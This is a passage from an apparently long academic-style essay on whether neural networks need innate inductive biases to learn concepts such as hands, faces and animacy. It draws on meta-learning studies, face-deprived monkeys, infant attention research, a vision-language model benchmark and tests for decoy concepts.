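Here *ℓ* is the error, *α* and *β* are step sizes, and the second gradient measures how the copy's error on the test strings depends on its starting weights. Suppose a network has only one weight, and the best value for each task lies between 4 and 6. Repeated rounds would move the starting value toward 5, which is at most 1 away from the best value for any task, whereas a starting value of 0 could be as much as 6 away.

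After 25,000 rounds, McCoy and Griffiths tested the LSTM on 56 languages not used in those rounds. It learned from nearly as few examples as a symbolic Bayesian program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, whereas an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many as that program. McCoy and Griffiths's LSTM took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian program took up to seven days.

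The effect on English was smaller. After training on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, the meta-trained LSTM had a perplexity of 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75, where lower means better next-word prediction. With a smaller network and one thirty-second of the text, the difference was larger, 51.2 against 57.4. The meta-trained network also tended to handle deeply nested phrases better, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". This is consistent with the prior, which includes an operation for repetition.

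### Is it really a prior?

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether the preference for simplicity was responsible. They generated 5,000 formal languages and varied how often meta-training used simple or complicated ones. If networks absorbed the preference in their training data, those that had mostly seen complicated languages should have learned new ones less well, but there was no clear difference.

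Goodale and colleagues then tried meta-training on one language at a time. Using only aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which consists of equal runs of three letters, helped at least as much as using all 5,000 together, but languages that can be recognised without counting or an expandable memory hardly helped. Meta-training also gave no benefit to GRUs, networks similar to LSTMs that earlier work had found unable to form the same kind of counter. The researchers concluded that meta-training had given the LSTMs useful mechanisms, probably including a counter, rather than a bias toward simple rules. The GRU comparison is good evidence for this, but they did not look for a counter in the networks' hidden layers.

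In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues start from a similar idea about transformers. They train a model on a formal language before natural language, and hypothesize that this helps if the formal language has the kinds of dependencies found in natural language and is within the architecture's computational limits. McCoy and Griffiths, however, found that ordinary pretraining did not work well for their purpose and that their meta-learning method was less effective for transformers than for LSTMs.

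*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. A Bayesian prior assigns a probability to every possible solution, and the learner weighs those probabilities against the data throughout learning. Meta-learning, by contrast, changes only where the search begins, and the later training objective contains no preference for simple rules.

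McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each new language early, after 6 passes through the data when there were 10 training strings and 15 passes when there were 100. Well and colleagues let training continue for about 55 passes. The error on the training strings fell, but the error on new strings tended to rise, especially in languages with many possible strings. In some other languages, the network appeared to do well because the test contained few new strings. In one, nearly 96 per cent of the test strings were "a" or "aa", both in the training set.

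Favourable starting weights count as an inductive bias under the broad definition, but further training can remove the bias, so an engineer would have to know when to stop. Stopping early could itself be considered part of the bias, because it keeps the network close to its starting weights. Well and colleagues accept this argument for certain simple models, but they object that meta-learning doesn't determine when to stop.

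Well and colleagues also found a limit to what the network had learned about counting. They trained it on 1,000 strings, each a run of As followed by an equally long run of Bs, with at most 16 of each letter. The network got a perfect score on the measure that McCoy and Griffiths had used, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. It correctly predicted the end of strings with up to 38 of each letter but was wrong on every longer string. An LSTM can represent the right rule, which works for strings of any length.

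The training data could hardly have exposed the mistake. Each additional pair of letters in a string has a probability of two-thirds, so only (2/3)³⁸ of the strings, or about one in 5 million, have more than 38 pairs. "Equal numbers" and "equal numbers up to about 38" therefore get almost the same average score. The second is a decoy concept, and the meta-trained network seems to have learned something close to it.

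But the network had not just memorised strings either, because after training on only ten, the longest with four of each letter, it found the right end for strings with up to 51 of each. This is hard to explain unless the starting weights already contained some approximate means of counting. Larger training sets never restored that range for this language, although they raised the limit from 21 to 82 for a language with runs of three letters. The results fit the account of Goodale and colleagues better than they fit a general preference for simple rules.

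The evidence for English is more doubtful. Another comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, rejects the conclusion that the simulations show rapid learning of English, and the difference in perplexity on the full text is only 0.08. Griffiths and colleagues cite the work as evidence that networks can acquire Bayesian priors through meta-training. That claim now looks too strong, but the narrower claim that starting weights can greatly speed up learning in a suitable domain is still well supported.

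All these studies infer what the networks learned from their outputs. The long strings test the concept much better than the average score does, but they don't show how a network counts. For vision, the results suggest choosing meta-training tasks that require a useful mechanism. An engineer can't sample "hand-like concepts" from a program, but could generate thousands of scenes in which something different moves the objects each time. A network meta-trained on those scenes might start out ready to learn the appearance of whatever moves objects, including hands.

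### Training on human similarity judgments

Another approach leaves the starting weights alone and changes how a network organises what it has already learned. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), using the odd-one-out task, in which a person chooses which of three pictures fits least well. Most people would presumably pick the leaf from a lizard, a dog and a leaf. A network might pick the dog, because the lizard and the leaf have similar colours and textures.

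People can't judge millions of triplets, so the researchers used a small set of human judgments to train a teacher. They applied a linear transformation to the representations of a large pretrained vision model so that the model's choices, and its uncertainty about them, resembled those of people. On new triplets, the teacher agreed with human choices 61.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. This is close to the estimated ceiling of 66.7 per cent set by disagreement among people.

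The researchers then used the teacher to group the photographs in ImageNet into clusters, draw triplets from them, and estimate how likely each picture was to be the odd one out. A second network, the student, learned to reproduce these probabilities. Its training objective was based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities *q* are from the teacher's probabilities *p*:

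*D* = Σ *p*_i log(*p*_i/*q*_i).

Suppose the teacher gives the three pictures probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.18, and it falls to zero if the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a single choice, because they also show the student when two or more pictures are almost equally likely.

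To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of human judgments, *Levels*. Some of its triplets contain pictures from broadly different categories, some require fine distinctions within one category, and others test where the boundary between categories lies. The models improved most on broad categories. Various vision models matched the majority human choice 36 to 57 per cent of the time before this training and 66 to 69 per cent afterwards. Individual people agreed with one another about 62 per cent of the time, but a model can exceed this figure because it is compared with the majority choice, which varies less than one person's.

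The students also became uncertain about more of the cases that people are uncertain about. On the broad triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and human response times rose from between about 0 and 0.18 to around 0.5. This is useful evidence about boundary cases, since people tend to take longer over difficult choices.

Unlike Treger and Ullman, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the representations directly. After training, pictures from the same everyday category usually moved closer together, those from the same broader category moved somewhat closer, and those from different broad categories moved apart. In one model, lizards moved from near some plants and fruits to near other animals. When a trained model and an untrained one disagreed, every human participant agreed more often with the trained model.

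The reorganised representations also helped with tasks other than the odd-one-out test. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on only one labelled picture per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. On a collection of natural photographs that image models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results don't show which concept a classifier used.

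The method is less certain to help with an inconspicuous feature. A hand that fills 1.5 per cent of a kitchen scene will rarely decide which of three pictures is the odd one out. The teacher's linear transformation can only combine or reweight features that the original model has, so if the model has no information about gaze, the transformation can't create it. People would need to judge pictures chosen to differ in gaze or in what a hand is doing. The researchers would then be using human labels to specify the concept again, in the form of comparisons rather than names.

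### Human judgments and infant vision at the start of training

Perceptual initialisation also uses human judgments, but before the main training instead of after it. A network first learns which images people find similar, then starts training on a much larger data set from the resulting weights. This bias can count as innate in the relative sense, but, as with meta-learning, later training may overwrite it. To check whether it lasted, researchers would have to compare the network's measures of image similarity with human judgments after the main training. Better accuracy on a later task would not be enough evidence, because it could simply reflect a good starting point.

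A developmental visual schedule introduces the bias through the order of the training images. Newborns see little fine detail, contrast or colour, and their vision improves over time. An engineer can imitate this by blurring the first training images and muting their colours, then making later images gradually clearer. Heavy blur removes the texture of an elephant's skin but leaves much of the animal's outline, so a network trained on such images has to rely more on shape at first. This might counter the preference for texture, provided the network keeps using shape once the images are sharp.

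For hands, the schedule might reduce reliance on the colour and texture of skin, but it could also blur away a pointing finger that is only 5 pixels wide. Pictures with the outline of one animal and the texture of another can test whether a network relies more on shape than on texture. A network could pass that test without a concept of a hand, since a bias towards shape applies equally to hands, gloves and teapots.

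### Guidance from language

Language groups things in ways that people find useful, and a pretrained language model can supply those groupings without new human judgments. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to use them when training ordinary image classifiers.

In explicit guidance, a frozen language model (one whose weights stay fixed) turns a description of each class into a vector. During training, the image network compares every pair of images in a batch, and the objective penalises it if its similarities differ from those between the descriptions. For *N* images, the full objective is

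*L* = *L*_class + (*λ*/*N*²)‖*S*_v − *S*_l‖²,

where *L*_class is the usual classification error, *S*_v contains the similarities between the image representations, *S*_l contains those between the corresponding descriptions, and *λ* sets the strength of the guidance. If the descriptions of a leopard and a cheetah have similar vectors, the network is under pressure to give their pictures similar representations too. The finished classifier doesn't need the language model.

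Implicit guidance puts a frozen block from a language model between the image network and the classifier, instead of adding such a penalty. Image features pass through this block, with small trainable layers on each side to make the dimensions fit, so the image network has to learn features that remain useful after the block transforms them.

Explicit guidance worked better than implicit guidance in ordinary classification. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, explicit guidance raised accuracy from 58.7 to 65.6 per cent, while implicit guidance raised it to 60.0. On CIFAR-10, a simpler collection with ten classes, explicit guidance added only 0.3 points with all the training data but about 5 points with a fifth of the data. Implicit guidance reduced accuracy there by 1.4 points with all the data.

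Some of the other tests show more clearly which concept the networks learned. In one, the network had to classify faces as male or female after training mostly on blonde women and non-blonde men. The ordinary network classified only 28 per cent of non-blonde women correctly, so it was largely using hair colour. Explicit guidance raised this to 48 per cent and implicit guidance to 54 per cent. In another test, most waterbirds were pictured over water and most landbirds over land. For waterbirds over land, accuracy rose from 12.5 per cent to 18 per cent with explicit guidance and 20 per cent with implicit guidance.

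It is uncertain how much of this improvement comes from the meaning of the descriptions. With two classes, the language model adds only one number to the class labels, the similarity between the two descriptions. Every pair of images from the same class has a target similarity of 1, whatever the background or hair colour. Explicit guidance might therefore help mainly by pulling the representations of all waterbirds together, and arbitrary vectors for the two classes might do that just as well. With 200 classes, as in TinyImageNet, there are 19,900 pairs of descriptions, so the language model can supply much more information about how the classes are related.

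Gowda and colleagues examined the networks' representations to some extent. Features from different kinds of picture, such as paintings and sketches, became more similar with guidance. With explicit guidance, the training objective partly rewards this similarity, so it is weak evidence of a better concept. They also mapped the image regions that influenced the output, and in their examples the guided networks relied less on hair and background. These maps are consistent with the higher accuracy on unusual cases, but they show where useful information was in the image rather than which concept the network formed from it. Even the better of the two guided networks still misclassified about 80 per cent of waterbirds on land, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

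## Are innate biases needed, or is enough experience sufficient?

Every learner has some inductive bias, so this dispute is about biases specific to a subject, such as faces, hands or agents. Such a bias is needed for a concept if a learner without it would not learn the concept from the experience it can expect to get. The same bias might therefore be necessary for one learner and make no difference to another. For example, an infant spends a few months watching a few people, while a large model may train on billions of captioned pictures.

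One way to answer this question is to withhold the experience and see what the learner can still do. Researchers can't do this to children, but they have reared monkeys that had never seen a face. Faces are more conspicuous than hands, but the results matter for the hand model because Ullman justified the model's built-in face detector by citing newborns' interest in faces.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

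Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, reported that monkeys kept from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months still preferred faces, both human and monkey, when they first saw photographs. They could also tell faces of either kind apart. For the next month, each monkey saw the faces of only one species. Soon afterwards it could tell those faces apart but had great difficulty with the other species. Sugita concluded that monkeys can process faces to some extent without experience, and that experience then narrows a broad prototype to fit the faces around them. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) counted work on face-deprived monkeys among the findings that had overturned much of the older view that face recognition depends mainly on perceptual experience.

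Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. Laboratory staff wearing welders' masks hand-reared three rhesus macaques, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The animals had toys, furry surrogates and several play sessions a day, so general neglect is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers scanned the monkeys' brains while the animals viewed pictures, and compared the scans with those of four normally reared monkeys.

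By about 200 days of age, a normally reared macaque has several face patches, small regions of the temporal lobe that respond more strongly to faces than to objects. The face-deprived monkeys had weak patches or none, and any they had varied from one scan to the next. With the parts of the cortex that preferred objects excluded, the pattern of face responses correlated at 0.72 between sessions in the normal monkeys and at 0.02 in the deprived ones. But the deprived monkeys had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. Their hand-selective areas were larger, averaging 311 cubic millimetres compared with 202 in the normal monkeys.

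The researchers also showed both groups photographs. In the 19 with prominent faces and hands, all four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The normal monkeys' preference appeared well before their face patches did. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their daily lives, and that this habit then shapes the cortex.

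The finding most relevant to the hand model is that the deprived monkeys picked hands out of still photographs, though nobody had labelled hands for them. A bias toward mover events could lead to this, since the masked keepers' hands must have done much of the moving. But the experiment can't separate this explanation from learning by reward. The keepers also used their hands to care for the monkeys and play with them, so a monkey that learned to look at whatever brought a reward would develop the same preference.

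### Did the monkeys lose a preference or never have one?

Arcaro and colleagues dispute Sugita's reading of his data. His deprived monkeys looked more at faces than at objects on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was their ability to tell faces apart. Both results were significant in his normal monkeys. This is a fair reason not to treat the study as proof of an innate preference, but the deprived monkeys may still have had one, since the average went in the predicted direction and noisy data can hide a real effect.

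The two tests also differed in that Sugita compared faces with objects, while Arcaro and colleagues mainly compared faces with hands in the same picture. A monkey with a mild innate preference for faces and a strong learned preference for hands could favor faces in the first test but not in the second.

The timing of the tests could also matter. Arcaro and colleagues showed their deprived monkeys no pictures of faces before 90 days of age, to avoid early exposure, and a preference present at birth could have faded by then. The review *Face processing in animal models* cites research on three-week-old rhesus monkeys, also reared without faces, as support for an early, coarse representation of faces that experience quickly refines. Arcaro and colleagues answer that a predisposition that needs experience to survive is weak and hard to distinguish from learning.

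Yet a weak and temporary predisposition can be enough for a proto-concept, as it is for imprinting goslings. The early bias may not have to be about faces. Margaret Livingstone, who also worked on the deprivation study, supports a model in which circuits below the cortex drive infants' early looking at faces, but she rejects the idea of a face template. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that a bias for certain curves and sizes, attention to movement or animacy, and the rewards that come with faces could together produce the preference. Both camps accept that newborns have some unlearned preferences, but they disagree about whether any of these is a preference for faces.

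In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) scanned normally reared macaques from the age of one month and found that face patches emerge over the first year, as these regions respond less and less to things other than faces. The monkeys could be learning faces, but the patches could also be maturing on a genetic schedule, as teeth do. The deprivation study is much stronger evidence that the patches depend on experience, because the deprived monkeys were old enough to have them and didn't.

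### Predictable places without innate categories

Arcaro and colleagues explain how face patches could be learned and still form in the same places in every normal monkey. Monkeys are born with a map in which neighbouring parts of the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the view. They look straight at faces, so faces mostly stimulate the part of the map for the centre of the view, where most face patches form. Scenes fill the edges of the view, and scene patches form in the part of the map for the edges. The same explanation covers the regions that respond to written text in people who can read, which also form in a consistent place although a detector for text can't have evolved.

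This qualifies the inaccessibility argument's claim that genes can't specify where the brain will store a learned concept. If genes lay out the map and most animals look at a thing in the same way, the concept will end up in roughly the same region across animals without any gene referring to it. A circuit could then connect to roughly the right region, though it would still have to find the right cells within it.

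But viewing habits can't be the whole explanation. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution activates regions*, taught adults blind from birth to recognise faces through a device that turns images into sound. After training, the fusiform gyrus, which responds to faces in sighted people, responded more to the trained faces than to other kinds of image turned into sound in the same way. These people had never seen a face, so something other than gaze must have helped cause the response to develop there. The result also weakens the suggestion that blind people's concept of a person must be somewhere unusual in the brain, though recognising face shapes is only a small part of that concept.

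### What other objects can teach about faces

Withholding faces from a network has a different effect from withholding them from a monkey. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every picture containing a face from the training set of AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying images. The network showed no significant deficit in categorising faces or telling them apart. It still developed units that responded selectively to faces, though they were less selective than those in a normally trained network.

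AlexNet has no innate face detector, and this version had no experience of faces, so its ability must have come from features it learned on other things. Even if Sugita's monkeys could tell faces apart at first sight, they too might have been using what they had learned from looking at toys, bodies and hands. Success after deprivation is therefore poor evidence for an innate bias unless researchers can also rule out transfer from other categories. Transfer doesn't explain as easily why Arcaro's monkeys didn't develop face patches. The strict test may be part of the reason, because the relevant regions did respond to faces, but less than to hands or objects.

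Experience can also come too late to have its usual effect. In *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) studied three face-deprived monkeys that had then spent 2, 3 or 5 years among faces. The two with less experience still looked more at hands. The third had lost that habit, but in all three, neurons in the temporal lobe responded to a mixture of faces and hands. The researchers could not reliably read a face's identity or expression from these neurons, although they could in normal monkeys. With only three animals, the difference between the monkeys with three and five years of experience might be chance, but in none of them did years of ordinary experience fully undo the effects of the first year. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review that also discusses these monkeys, leaves open whether they had missed a critical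 period or had continued to have different visual experience from other monkeys.

### How infants use faces and hands

Human infants see many faces at first, but hands become more prominent later. Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, note that several research groups had put head cameras on older infants for other purposes, and all remarked on how few faces appeared in the footage, even when the infant was playing with an adult. Hands, both the infant's and the adult's, were common. This rules out one possible argument for an innate bias toward hands, that infants seldom see them.

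Yu and Smith studied how infants come to look at the same thing as another person. They put eye trackers on parents and their one-year-olds, gave them three toys at a time and told them to play as they normally would. The infants looked at their parent's face only about 12 per cent of the time, while parents looked at their infant's face 37 per cent of the time. Even so, they looked at the same toy at the same time for about a third of the session. When a parent looked at a toy first, the infant looked at it too after 0.8 seconds on average.

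The infants followed hands to find the toy a parent was looking at, and can't have relied mainly on the parent's gaze. Just before they joined a parent in looking at a toy, the share of time they spent looking at the parent's face rose, but it peaked at only 27 per cent. Someone was holding a toy 93 per cent of the time, and people usually look at an object they are handling. Their eyes reach the object first, but a hand is easier to follow because it moves more slowly and ends up touching the object.

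The 2012 gaze learner relies on people looking at what they reach for, and in Yu and Smith's sessions the eyes and hands did tend to be directed at the same object during ordinary play. But if hands almost always reveal where someone is looking, an infant can use hand position as a substitute for gaze direction and has little reason to learn about eyes. A test of joint attention with toys in reach would not show which of the two the infant had learned.

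Infants have some sensitivity to gaze from birth. Yu and Smith cite experiments in which newborns looked to one side faster if a face's eyes had just moved that way. The effect depends on a still, frontal face with targets to its left and right. When several possible targets are close together on the same side, even two-year-olds fail to pick out the right one from gaze alone. The newborn results are some evidence of an early bias, but neither that bias nor two years of experience produces accurate gaze following when other cues are absent.

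Infants also learn to predict the actions of hands earlier than those of a mechanical claw. *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* (Theuer, Koch and colleagues, 2024) collects experiments that measured the age at which infants start to look at an object before a reaching hand gets there. They do so from about 7 months if the hand then lifts the object, but only from about 11 months if the hand stops when it touches the object. With a claw, they do so from about 11 months if it lifts the object and about 18 months if it stops.

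The gap between lifting and merely touching fits a bias toward mover events, because only lifting moves the object. The gap between hands and claws could come from experience, because infants see far more hands than claws, or from an early preference for animate agents. Infants also predict actions better once they can perform them, which watching alone does not explain.

To show that learning could produce this order, Theuer and colleagues built CAPRI², a model trained on simulated reaching events. Over 30 training phases of 100 sequences each, the actors gradually become less like typical hands. The model learns to predict the goals of hands before those of claws, as infants do, so the delay for claws doesn't require an innate rule that machines lack goals. But during training the model receives a label for each event, such as "reach" or "transport", and its input includes a number for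 how much the actor resembles an agent. An infant would need a source for both, possibly a built-in detector for self-propelled motion or mover events.

### Eight models and two hundred people

Large models provide the closest test of whether a great deal of experience is enough. Treger and Ullman gave the same test to 200 adults and eight vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. None of the models had special training for it.

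In the animate videos, as in the icon experiments, an actor such as a girl or a dog moves to one of two objects, which then swap places. The viewer chooses which of two pictures is more likely to come next, and the correct picture shows the actor going to the same object rather than the same place. In the inanimate videos, a pendulum pushes a ball or another lifeless thing toward an object, and the correct picture shows it going to the same place. Each person watched one video. Each model answered for all 100 videos of each kind, using up to ten frames sampled from each video. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

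The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, is the percentage of "same object" choices for animate actors minus the percentage for inanimate ones. A viewer who ignored the difference between the two kinds of video would score zero.

| | Correct, animate | Correct, inanimate | Difference in "same object" choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 81% | 56 points |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 73 points |
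| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 53 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 42 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 31 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 points |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | −3 points |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | −5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | −12 points |

Qwen 3.5 Plus scored higher than people on both kinds of video, but the differences were not statistically significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores also did not differ significantly from people's on either kind. The other models scored significantly lower than people on at least one.

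Treger and Ullman also asked the models whether each actor was animate, and the models averaged 98 per cent correct. From this they argue that most of the models can identify an animate agent but don't infer that it will pursue a goal. They write that six of the eight models scored between 35 and 53 per cent on the animate videos, but their table shows only five in that range. The sixth-lowest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 63 per cent.

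The argument looks right for four of the models. They labelled the actors correctly, but animacy made no clear difference to their predictions. These models had a concept of animacy in the sense that they could sort things by it, but they did not use it for this inference.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the same object for 37 per cent of the animate actors but only 6 per cent of the inanimate ones, a gap far too large to be chance. It therefore responded to the difference between the videos, but it also had a strong tendency to predict that any actor would return to the same place. GPT-5.2 had the opposite tendency and often predicted that inanimate actors would follow objects. An accuracy score on only one kind of video cannot separate a model's sensitivity to animacy from its general tendency to predict one outcome.

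Even the models that did well may not have been responding to the actor. Only the inanimate videos contain a pendulum, so a model could use it as a cue that a mechanical push is coming and that pushes repeat. A model might also have learned that girls like cake without learning that agents in general have goals. Treger and Ullman describe an infant experiment that doesn't depend on such familiar associations. Five-month-olds watched a plain box start to move across a table by itself. When they saw the box approach one of two objects, they expected it to prefer that object, as if it were an agent. The box's motion was the only evidence that it was animate. Testing the models the same way, with an unfamiliar object and no pendulum, would be more informative than testing them with girls and suitcases.

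The comparison with people also has limits. A quarter of the adults gave the "wrong" answer for animate actors, and they may have had good reason to, since a dog might well go back to the same spot. Treger and Ullman point out that infants of 6 to 9 months reach about 75 per cent in a similar task with animate agents. But in the original infant experiments, performance with inanimate objects was close to chance, and the preference for repeated paths develops later, so infants of that age would match adults on only half of this test.

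The results do show that a model can reach human-level performance on this task without a built-in animacy detector, since Qwen 3.5 Plus did so through its general training. One model's failure doesn't prove that ordinary training can't teach the distinction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely distinguished the two kinds of video, but Claude Opus 4.6, a later model from the same company, clearly did.

It is less clear what kind of experience was responsible. Treger and Ullman note that large models can be trained on trillions of pieces of text and billions of captioned images. Most of the text was written by people who already divide the world into agents and things, and who often mention what agents want. A model trained on such text learns human categories from people's descriptions, much as the image classifiers with language guidance did. Infants, by contrast, have to work out who has goals before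 they can understand descriptions of goals.

### The same argument about language

Linguists have had a similar dispute for decades. Many think children can learn grammar only because they are born with expectations about what grammars are like. Large language models learn to produce grammatical text without a built-in grammar, so they might seem to refute this view.

However, children need far less data than large language models. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that a person learns language from some 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions, more than 10,000 times the upper estimate. Language models trained on a human amount of text are much less impressive, which Griffiths and colleagues take as evidence that the models lack human-like inductive biases. That seems right, but the missing biases need not be about grammar. A child also sees what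 people are talking about, gets answers to questions and has a different learning mechanism, any of which might reduce the number of words needed.

Some critics make a stronger claim, that language models can't learn grammar from any amount of text. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply to 25 commentaries on their earlier defence of language models, and they reject what they call the String Statistics Strawman. It goes roughly like this:

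1. A language is a system that generates sentences from structured representations.
2. Language models learn statistics about strings of words.
3. Noam Chomsky showed in 1957 that such statistics can't capture a language in the sense of step 1.
4. So language models don't capture language in that sense.

Futrell and Mahowald object that Chomsky's point applied to simple models of which word follows which. A system trained on strings can still form structured representations to predict them, just as people learn spoken language from sound but can represent more than sounds. Similarly, knowing that a vision network receives only pixels isn't enough to tell whether it has a concept of a hand, so one has to examine the network to find out.

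Nativists' best example concerns English questions. To turn "the dog is hungry" into a question, English speakers move "is" to the front. A learner who has seen only short sentences could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" or to move the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "the dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the first "is" gives "is the dog that barking is hungry", which no English speaker would say. The rule about the first "is" is a decoy concept, and nativists have long argued that children avoid it because they are born expecting rules to depend on the structure of a sentence.

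In experiments that Futrell and Mahowald cite, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later found that models trained on the same data with a different, more realistic objective learned the rule based on grammatical structure. These models still had a bias, because a training objective can be a source of bias. The new objective gave them a general preference that happened to favour the right rule, without anyone building in an expectation about grammar.

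This counts against the claim that only a specific innate bias can lead a learner to the structural rule, and also against the idea that the data alone determine what is learned. Futrell and Mahowald take a moderate position. They think language models are a source of hypotheses about how people learn and represent language, but not a replacement for linguistic theory. They also grant that the models' representations don't always generalise as people's do.

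### Giving a network a child's experience

Griffiths and colleagues call for training networks in more developmentally plausible ways. For visual concepts, the natural choice of data is video from a camera worn on a child's head, which gives a network far less data than large models get, and no captions. If a network with no built-in detector for hands or motion learned to recognize hands from such video, that would show that infants' visual experience contains enough information for a fairly general learner to do so.

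But such a network would still have biases. Its architecture may treat all parts of the image alike, and its training objective often trains it to ignore certain changes to an image, such as a change of colour or a shift to one side. The video is also biased, because it records what the child chose to face. If infants have an innate tendency to turn toward hands that are handling things, their footage will show many such hands, and a network trained on it will benefit from that tendency without having it. The network's success would then show that a learner doesn't need the bias if someone who has it collected the data.

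A failure would be just as hard to interpret. The network might fail to learn the concept of a hand because it lacks a bias toward hands, but it would also lack touch, a body and any choice about where to look, and its learning algorithm might need more examples than an infant's brain does. To show that the missing bias was the cause, researchers would have to add it, keep the network and the video the same, and find that the network then learned the concept. Even that would show only that this network needed the bias when trained on this much video, since another algorithm might have learned the concept without it.

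## How can one tell whether the intended concept is in the network?

A detector trained from mover events may have learned "hand", or it may have learned "thing that is moving an object". An ordinary test can easily miss the difference. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a researcher tests the detector on 1,000 pictures and wants it to pick out the ones with a hand:

| | Hand | No hand |
|---|---|---|
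| Something is moving an object | 480 | 20 |
| Nothing is moving an object | 30 | 470 |

The two concepts give the same answer for 950 of the pictures and differ only for the 30 hands at rest and the 20 pictures in which something else, such as a mechanical claw, is moving the object. A detector that has learned "thing that is moving an object" perfectly would therefore score 95 per cent as a hand detector. A detector that has learned "hand" but misses some blurred hands, and so scores 94 per cent, would look worse. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, because the first detector would still be right about 95 per cent of the time.

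### Four kinds of picture

The researcher needs pictures on which the two concepts disagree as often as they agree. She could photograph a hand and a claw at the same table, each lifting a cup and each at rest, and take 100 pictures of each kind. Different concepts would then respond to different cells:

| Picture | "Hand" | "Thing moving an object" | "Hand moving an object" | "Kind of thing that moves objects" |
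|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand lifting a cup | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hand at rest | yes | no | no | yes |
| Claw lifting a cup | no | yes | no | yes |
| Claw at rest | no | no | no | yes |

As a hand detector, "thing moving an object" now gets 200 of 400 pictures right, which is no better than guessing. The last column shows what the hand model might have learned if claws had made many of the moves in its training videos. A few pictures of vases would show whether a detector that responds to all four kinds of picture responds to everything.

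The detector's average output for each kind of picture is worth checking as well as its accuracy. Suppose the averages are 0.9 for moving hands, 0.6 for resting hands, 0.5 for moving claws and 0.2 for resting claws. With a cutoff of 0.55, the detector would get nearly every picture right, provided the individual scores stay close to these averages. But showing a hand instead of a claw raises the output by 0.4 on average, and showing movement instead of rest raises it by 0.3. The detector has learned a mixture of the two concepts, and a slightly different cutoff would reveal this by lowering its accuracy.

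The test can only rule out decoys that someone has thought of. A detector that responds to bare skin, for example, will pass, since the claw has none. Adding gloves doubles the number of cells to eight, and each further yes-or-no feature doubles it again. With five suspected decoys, trying every combination would take 64 kinds of picture.

### What it takes to match a person's concept

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) builds a general definition on the same idea of changing one thing at a time. If a person had a knob for each of her concepts, turning the "hand" knob would swap a claw for a hand and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. She could turn the knobs and watch the numbers inside the network. If she can work out which number goes with which knob, she can give the number and its knob the same name without being misled.

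In symbols, a number *M*_j inside the network matches a concept if

*M*_j = *μ*_j(*G*_π(j), *N*_j),

where *G*_π(j) is the one concept that the number tracks, *N*_j is random noise, and the function *μ*_j meets two conditions:

- As long as the concept keeps its value, *M*_j stays the same whatever else changes in the scene.
- As the value of the concept rises, the average of *M*_j always rises or always falls.

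The detector in the example fails the first condition. Suppose that, when the researcher doesn't control the movement, half of the hands and half of the claws are lifting something. The average output for hands is then 0.75. When she fixes the movement, the output for hands becomes 0.9 or 0.6, a shift of 0.15, and the output for claws shifts by the same amount. Both shifts would be zero if the output tracked only "hand". If she instead treats the output as a measure of movement and varies whether a hand or a claw is moving, the shifts are 0.2, so the output is closer to "hand" than to "moving" but matches neither.

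The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which Marconato and colleagues point out is too weak on its own. A number might depend only on how far a hand is open but have the same value at 20 and 80 per cent open, so nobody could read openness from it. The second condition rules out such cases.

Two concepts can meet these conditions even if they nearly always occur together in the training data. Hands and movement go together in the videos because people filmed hands doing things, but hands can also be still, and other things, such as claws, can move. Ordinary footage therefore provides little evidence about whether a network distinguishes the two. To test this, someone has to change the scene so that one appears without the other, or find examples where this already happens.

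The definition also depends on whose concepts they are. The biological processes that ripen an apple cause its appearance, but most people judge ripeness by its redness. A doctor and a patient may need different concepts for the same scan. Marconato and colleagues don't require a perfect match, since people communicate well without agreeing exactly on what words mean.

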